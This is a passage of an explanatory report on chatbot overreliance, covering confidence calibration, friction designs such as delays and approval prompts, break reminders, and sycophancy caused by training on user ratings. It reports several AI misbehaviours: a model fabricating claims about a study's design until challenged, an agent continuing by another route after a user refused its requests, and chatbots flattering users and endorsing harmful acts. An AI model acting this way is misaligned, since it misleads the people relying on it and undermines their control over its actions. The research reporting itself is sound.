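- **Self-rating.** The developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. This is cheap and works with any model, but the number is itself something the model has learned to produce.
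- **Repeated sampling.** The developer puts the same question to the model many times and counts how many answers agree in meaning. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have shown up as doubt. The method costs more computing, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

Developers can then correct the raw number against questions with known answers. If answers that score 90% are right only 70% of the time, the system shows 70%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn the corrected number back into words. They built a list of hedging phrases, each with the level of confidence it conveys, and had a language model rewrite answers using the phrases closest to the corrected number. This reduced the mismatch between wording and accuracy by up to 58% in tests on five open models, although language models, not human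 readers, judged how confident each phrase sounded.

### What a stated 70% means

A stated confidence of 70% is calibrated if about 70% of the answers given with that confidence are right. Calibration is a property of the whole group, since any single answer is either right or wrong.

Besides being calibrated, a chatbot's confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. If the chatbot in the example labelled every answer "80%", it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user wouldn't know which 20 to check. Researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The flags in the example score about 83%.

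The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30 and stating 50% gives 0.25. The expected score is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one, which makes the score useful for training as well as testing.

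### How well stated confidence matches results

Models differ widely in how well they judge their chances of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with every answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and was one of five models that did worse than random guessing.

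Developers have since replaced most of those models, but the differences remain. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked newer models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly every answer and was right about 82% of the time. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90% confidence or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. With irrelevant documents added to the folder, its confidence on such answers averaged 93.5%, but it was right 88.9% of the time. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the real gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

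The gap can be far larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average forecast for the 87 problems that met the study's conditions was 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). The study kept only problems with high forecasts, which favours overestimates, and a forecast of success is not quite the same as confidence in a finished answer. Still, the forecasts were informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above and 5 of the other 70, and its discrimination was 71%.

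Developers can largely fix confidence scores that are too high but still rank answers usefully, by adjusting the scores to match how often the answers are right. Poor ranking is harder to fix, because this adjustment gives all answers with the same raw score the same new score, whether they are right or wrong.

The ranking is poor when users see only the chatbot's ordinary wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions without requesting confidence ratings. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, a discrimination of 56%. At those rates, a user in the worked example who rejected every hedged answer would avoid about 5 errors but lose about 9 right answers, leaving her worse off than if she had ignored the hedges.

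The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong. They hedged these wrong guesses about as rarely as their other errors. The researchers had told the models to answer concisely and had kept their reasoning to a minimum. Both choices may have reduced hedging, but many real products are also designed to give short, quick replies.

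### What people do with the signal

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. In the first of two experiments, people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78% on discrimination, a measure of how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 60% and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

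In the second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers' confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then simulated a chatbot with honest wording by keeping only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

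On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves, but honest wording did not make those choices more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer than the model's. Any confidence signal is therefore limited on its own, because a user who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs other help, such as a good source or someone who knows the subject.

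Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In experiments reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% for the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". A chatbot that doesn't hedge therefore still conveys a good deal of confidence. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

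Hedges and highlights can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two hard questions from the law-school entrance test and estimate the contents of two jars from photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's less probable words in red, or with an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the law-school questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer.

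| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words in red | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 37% | 42% |

The words highlighted in red were those to which the model had assigned a low probability. Such words are not always factually doubtful, and nobody told participants how the system chose them. Highlighting made participants 18 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice but 14 points more likely to reject right advice, though the second change could be due to chance. Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong. If the same changes held for 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, people would accept about 4 fewer wrong answers and reject about 11 more right ones.

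The reminder did best, which complicates the case against blanket warnings. Although it was the same on every answer, people accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Everyone had worked out an answer first, so the reminder may have sent them back to their own reasoning. The evidence is thin, however. The improvement was barely statistically significant in a study with many comparisons, and it did not appear in the jar task. General warnings also did little in several other trials.

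Showing people how unsure a system is can reassure them. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no reliable differences. Word shading raised agreement with the chatbot from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw none, perhaps because studying the scores felt like checking. The shading was based on word probabilities and the other scores on the model's self-ratings, so differences between the displays could come from the level of detail, the type of estimate, or both.

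A bare percentage may also mean different things to different people. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, eight chatbot users discussed designs with labels such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

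In the same project, 5,151 Americans each judged one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when it came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when it came with a low-confidence one. That is a small effect for a change from "30%" to "85%" confidence. The experiment measured opinions rather than reliance, so it can't show whether people would have acted differently. Developers could at least test plainer wording, such as "about 7 in 10 answers like this one are right".

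### Explanations and sources as trust cues

Users who can't judge an answer directly judge it by the text around it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers accompanied only by a statement of certainty. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. The researchers suggest that preference training may favour long, convincing explanations because raters like them. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it generates the text that best fits that answer, including arguments for a wrong one.

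Sources are more useful because readers can open them, but many readers treat the link itself as evidence. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said links made it seem that the system had done research. Another said she probably wouldn't check them if she were in a hurry. The interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which makes checking quicker and a mismatch between the two easier to spot.

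Sánchez distinguishes a citation, which the model merely asserts, from a "receipt", which someone else can check against a fixed document. While helping with the study, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in its account, challenged them and then checked the documents, after which the model admitted the fabrications. This is a single incident, but it shows how accurate figures can lend credibility to the claims around them. A developer that displays sources should therefore test whether each cited passage supports the sentence it accompanies, because the links may otherwise raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

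### Whether honest doubt pays

Developers may hesitate to show a system's doubt because doing so lowers users' ratings. Bo and colleagues found that people who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the plain version. In the study by Warren and colleagues, participants had a slightly better opinion of the chatbot when it signaled high confidence than when it signaled low confidence. Once they learned whether the answer was right, trust fell further among those who had seen a high-confidence signal. A company that collects ratings right after each answer would record the better opinions but miss the later drop in trust.

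Training can instead reward a model for being honest about its uncertainty. A developer can ask the model for a probability with each answer and use the Brier score as part of the reward, so that overstating its confidence lowers its average reward. The developer can also penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know". If a right answer gets 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" gets 0, guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. Too heavy a penalty would make the model decline questions it usually gets right, so the developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. It might want a higher threshold for drug doses than for film trivia.

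Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to use this kind of scoring, because developers compete on those tests and a separate hallucination test would not remove the reward for guessing on the others. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, already penalises wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and also the highest accuracy, 79%, which suggests that a model can know more and also guess less.

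Better confidence estimates protect users only if the product acts on them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. When confidence is low, the chatbot could search the web, ask for a missing detail or decline to answer. Developers who can't show that their estimates separate right answers from wrong ones have little reason to display them, since a precise-looking number would encourage users to overtrust the answer.

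These methods all need questions with answers that someone can check. If a user asks whether his ex-wife secretly despises him, the developer has no results to check a stated 70% against, so the percentage would be false precision. Beliefs about what other people think or feel were also the kind that Claude most often distorted in the study by Sharma and colleagues. For such questions, it is more honest for the chatbot to say plainly that it has heard one side and can't know.

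## Slowing the interaction: delays, confirmations, breaks and time limits

Users may accept an answer before they notice a warning that it could be wrong, so developers can also add friction, a deliberate step or delay that makes users stop and think before they accept an answer or continue. Friction can get people to examine an answer before acting on it, and it can limit how much of their lives the product takes up. A design may do one without the other. For example, a student who checks every answer may still talk to a chatbot for six hours a night.

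| Tool | What happens | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The user commits to an answer, then sees the AI's | Thinking | Trials with mixed results |
| Plain delay | The answer appears after a fixed wait | Thinking | Trials, with little sign that waiting alone helps |
| Confirmation | An AI agent asks before it acts | Thinking | Mostly from programmers, who approve nearly everything |
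| Break reminder | A message suggests stopping after a long session | Less use | Indirect, from social media |
| Time limit | The product closes after a set time | Less use | Indirect, from social media |

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone reason at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing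 designs:

- **Answer first.** They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait.** They saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows what people did when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
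|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Making people answer first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it cut overreliance by a quarter. But on meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% with the AI but without the designs, so the designs seem to have also led people to miss some good advice. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or asking.

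Later studies with language models suggest that the time available to the user matters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem, using documents of varying quality. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments.

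| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With plenty of time, people who started alone tended to write better essays, although the differences between individual groups could be due to chance. Under time pressure, the order reversed, and people who had to wait for the chatbot did worst. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. The researchers never saw this chatbot misrepresent a document in their tests, so the experiment measured how well people thought rather than how often they accepted errors. The results are still a reason not to make hurried users work alone first.

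Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The failure was milder in an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking became reliably better at also choosing the best replacement.

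In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking users questions about an AI's reasoning. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was reliable only when compared with the "what if" group, not with the group that answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group judged the drafts less accurately than the group that answered no questions. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but its results don't establish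 that this works better than asking no questions.

### Extra steps that reassure people

Some extra steps make people less careful. Many assistants now ask users what they want before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the reply appeared. Two of every three replies broke a requirement that was on the screen the whole time. For example, one offered installation in two weeks to a person who needed it within one.

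| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because replies given after the questions fitted people's stated preferences better. But people who were asked the questions also felt better understood and spent less time reading. They accepted a faulty reply more often when the fault was in a part of the plan that the questions had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). A user who has already chosen her own answer can compare it with the AI's. Stating only her preferences doesn't give her that comparison, and it gives her a reason to think that the AI will respect them.

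Friction that does make people work can take more time than the chatbot saves. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with six awkward versions of a chatbot. One made users draft their own response before it replied, another replied only with questions, and a third showed its text for 15 seconds at a time. With every version, people took longer on average than when they wrote without AI. They felt the writing was more their own than with an ordinary chatbot, but less so than when they wrote alone. Drafting first added the least frustration. The version that required prompts of at least 20 words added the most, and one participant got around it by typing rows of repeated letters. The study did not measure whether the friction helped people catch errors.

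A rough calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a 30-second wait reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 64% to 48%, as the forcing designs did on average. Over 100 answers, the user would wait 50 minutes. If 20 of the answers were wrong, the waits would prevent about three errors, or one for roughly every 16 minutes of waiting. If only 5 were wrong, preventing one error would take over an hour of waiting. That is reasonable for avoiding a wrong drug dose but far too long for film trivia. As chatbots improve, friction on every answer becomes harder to justify, and developers have more reason to save it for answers that are doubtful or could do serious harm. They could also add friction when a user shows signs of overreliance, such as repeated copying and pasting, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* suggests.

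### What a plain delay does

A plain delay is the easiest kind of friction to build, because the developer only has to hold back the answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested delays on 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. About half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Everyone could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply, after which the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

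People sent about as many prompts and copied and pasted about as often whether they waited 2 seconds or 20, and they reported similar effort and frustration. But longer waits made the answers seem more thoughtful, although the same model wrote them all. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

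Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. A plain delay can therefore lead people to believe a chatbot is thinking when it isn't. It may also lead them to trust wrong answers, but the study doesn't show this. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the three wait times, and the researchers did not count how many errors people accepted.

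Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait may have worked differently from Tan and colleagues' delay because each person had a photograph to look at and a specific question to answer. Tan and colleagues' participants had asked the chatbot to produce something and had less to do while they waited. Developers could give people a task during the pause. Tan and colleagues suggest that a learning app could ask what the user expects the answer to include, though they didn't test this.

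Deliberate delays can also be dishonest. In the 2021 experiment, the message about processing the image was untrue because the simulated AI had nothing to process. Many current models do take time to reason, and a product can truthfully say so. But if a developer adds a wait to make users reflect, labeling it "thinking" would mislead them. Tan and colleagues recommend telling users about such delays or letting them control the pace.

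### Confirmation before an agent acts

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or paying for a flight. Overreliance on an agent can cause harm before the user has read anything, so many agents first display a prompt asking the user to approve or refuse the action. In their 2025 paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues list an extra click like this among the ways to slow people down at critical moments.

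Confirmation prompts only help if people read what they are approving. Most of the evidence comes from programmers using coding agents, which edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention.

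A better test includes commands that people should refuse. According to a second-hand account by Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, because the automatic check lets its agent work longer without supervision. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if repetition wears down attention.

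Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but so many rejections suggest that they read the plans. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job in ordinary language, whereas a permission prompt may be one of hundreds and often shows a command without its consequences. For example, approving a routine-looking setup script allows whatever code is inside it to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask "Allow this action?" and give no context.

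Too many confirmation prompts can lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, experienced users do so in more than 40% of sessions, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users may therefore have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention.

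These findings may not carry over to personal agents. A programmer can often restore a damaged file, but nobody can unsend an email or easily recover money from a fraudster. People might read "Pay £240" more carefully than a line of code because they understand it, or less carefully because they bought the agent to avoid such chores.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that agents should ask for extra confirmation when it can't. An agent that orders groceries could buy the usual items without asking, but stop before paying an unfamiliar shop and explain that the payment is final. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a related approach, in which people with no software background set standing rules for everyday actions in plain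 language.

Developers should also make a user's refusal apply to the result the user wanted to prevent, not just to one way of achieving it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

### Break reminders and time limits

Chatbot companies have also begun to encourage breaks. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would show reminders during long sessions from 4 August that year. The example message reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users can dismiss the reminder with one click and continue.

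OpenAI said that it wanted to keep users in control of their time, and that it would adjust the reminders until they felt natural. That is a doubtful goal, because users may not notice a reminder that never bothers them. The announcement did not specify how long a session had to be before a reminder appeared, or how many people stopped when they saw one. Counting those who stopped would not be enough to show whether the reminders work, since someone who closes the app at midnight may open it again five minutes later. A fair test would randomly show the reminders to some heavy users and not others, then compare the two groups' total use, sleep and time with friends over several months.

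Character.AI went much further with minors, announcing in October 2025 that it would close open-ended chat to users under 18 by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. A closure doesn't rely on teenagers' willpower, but the company has to know which users are under 18. It also removes harmless and comforting conversations along with harmful ones. Fewer hours on Character.AI would not by themselves show that young people were better off, because those users might have moved to another chatbot.

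Research on social media, summarised by Chen and Gero, provides indirect evidence. Time limits, lockouts, delayed access and reminders of users' goals have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling and made people feel more in control, but they have also annoyed people. These measures could be less effective in chatbots, because someone confiding in a companion may feel that a reminder has cut off a friend, and may be less glad of a reason to stop than someone scrolling through strangers' videos.

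Short sessions don't necessarily prevent attachment. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder at parting even though they talked for only five to ten minutes each weekday. Even a 15-minute limit would not have affected any of them. Time limits are better suited to protecting sleep, schoolwork and friendships from very heavy use.

### Which kinds of use go with dependence

Break reminders, and some of the laws that now require them, are based on the assumption that long sessions are a warning sign. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly about their chatbot use and whether they felt dependent on chatbots. Of the 290, 74 said they did.

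| Measure of use | Typical answer, dependent | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|
| How often they use it | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| How their use has changed | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Length of a single session | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Time since first use | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Frequency of use had the strongest correlation with how dependent people felt, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for change in use was 0.35. The researchers counted only large differences between the groups, so session length may have a weaker link that they did not report.

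The result is also better evidence about habitual reliance than about emotional dependence. Participants described turning to a chatbot first for every question, or being unable to start a project without it. Only five of the 74 mentioned companionship as a reason for use, and on average the dependent group disagreed with the statements in existing dependence questionnaires. Because the result comes from a single survey, it can't show whether frequent use causes dependence or the other way round.

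Other research does link time to dependence. Milton and colleagues cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people who spent more time using a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The two results can both be right, because total time is different from session length. A student who opens a chatbot 20 times a day for three minutes uses it for an hour a day without ever having a long session. She would never see a reminder set to appear 45 minutes into a session, but a man who spends one evening a month planning a holiday with the chatbot would.

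Developers already have better measures than session length, such as how often someone returns and whether that number is rising. They could use these to offer a weekly summary, or to ask users whether they are happy with the change. They shouldn't treat frequent use as proof of either dependence or satisfaction, since a programmer may consult a chatbot 50 times a day for her job. When OpenAI announced break reminders, it said that it cares less about time spent than about whether users got what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. But among Milton and colleagues' participants, more frequent use was associated with feeling dependent, so a company that counts returns as success needs another way to tell a useful product from one that people struggle to stop using.

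### Annoyance, switching and distress

People tend to dislike the friction that helps them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A company that keeps only the features users rate highly would probably remove the protective ones. But low ratings don't show that friction works. One of Chen and Gero's participants said the 15-second display would only frustrate people, and nothing in their study disproves this.

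Annoyed users may also move to a product with no friction. Others stay but get around it, like the programmers who switch off permission prompts and the participant who typed rows of letters to meet a word count. If the heaviest users leave first, a limit could make a company's own figures look better while the people it was meant for lose any other protection the product gave them. This risk is a good reason to prefer limits that users choose, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a brief reminder or a confirmation before a large payment is unlikely to drive many people away.

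Interrupting someone in distress is the most serious risk. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user of a companion chatbot who reported having a panic attack "after waking up and finding the site unavailable". This is one person's account of an outage, but a lockout could have the same effect on someone who relies on the chatbot to calm down. A timer also runs out regardless of the topic, so it could interrupt a conversation about suicide.

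Letting a conversation continue can be dangerous too. ChatGPT reinforced Allan Brooks's false beliefs for weeks, and a pause might have helped if it had led him to talk to a friend. Developers therefore need to consider what is happening in a conversation as well as how long it has lasted. If a user seems to be in crisis, the chatbot should postpone the routine break reminder, stay available and help the user reach a person. If the chatbot has been reinforcing a delusion for hours, it should stop before suggesting a break, because otherwise it will continue to reinforce the delusion when the user returns.

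## Warmth, flattery and training for approval

Delays and breaks don't change a chatbot's answers, so developers also have to consider what they reward in training and which features they build.

An engagement-optimised assistant is one that a company has trained or designed so that people use it longer, return more often or rate it higher. Companies can do this in three ways.

| What the company does | Example | How it can go wrong |
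|---|---|---|
| Trains on users' ratings | A thumbs up makes similar answers more likely | Users rate agreeable answers above accurate ones |
| Chooses product changes by use | It keeps whichever version brings more people back | People return to something that doesn't help them |
| Adds features that discourage leaving | A companion pleads when the user says goodbye | The feature works on people who want to go |

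A company can truthfully say it has never built a feature to keep people talking and still train its system on ratings that favour flattery.

### How ratings turn into flattery

In post-training, developers usually score a model's answers by combining several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatteringly. The scores below are invented.

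| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal (accuracy and safety) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 20% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 35% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If ratings have weight w, the candid answer wins when 0.2(1 − w) is greater than 0.3w, which is when w is below 40%. Suppose ratings count for 20%, and two teams each propose raising that weight by 15 points. Either change alone brings it to 35%, which leaves the candid answer ahead, so both changes pass their separate tests. Together they raise the weight to 50%, and training starts to favour flattery, although nobody at the company wanted that.

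Real training involves many more signals, but something similar seems to have happened when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

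OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company also tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. These users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also influenced the training, and a trial that measures approval is a poor way to detect a model that has learned to win approval by flattery.

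OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million. The company has since promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good and nobody can measure them precisely.

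### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes a user who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

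Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A typical model clearly took a side on only about 1,430 of them. On average, the models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a side, so a typical model endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after flattery than after criticism.

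| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and apologised or admitted fault in 75% of them after the chatbot criticised them and 50% after it flattered them. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

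These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so they don't show how flattery compares with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who grew more confident may have been right.

The researchers also varied whether the replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like in one experiment, and whether people thought a person or an AI had written them in another. Flattery swayed people about equally in each case. A developer therefore can't remove the harm just by making the chatbot sound colder or labelling its replies as AI-written, which is consistent with the weak results for warning banners.

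### Three weeks of agreement

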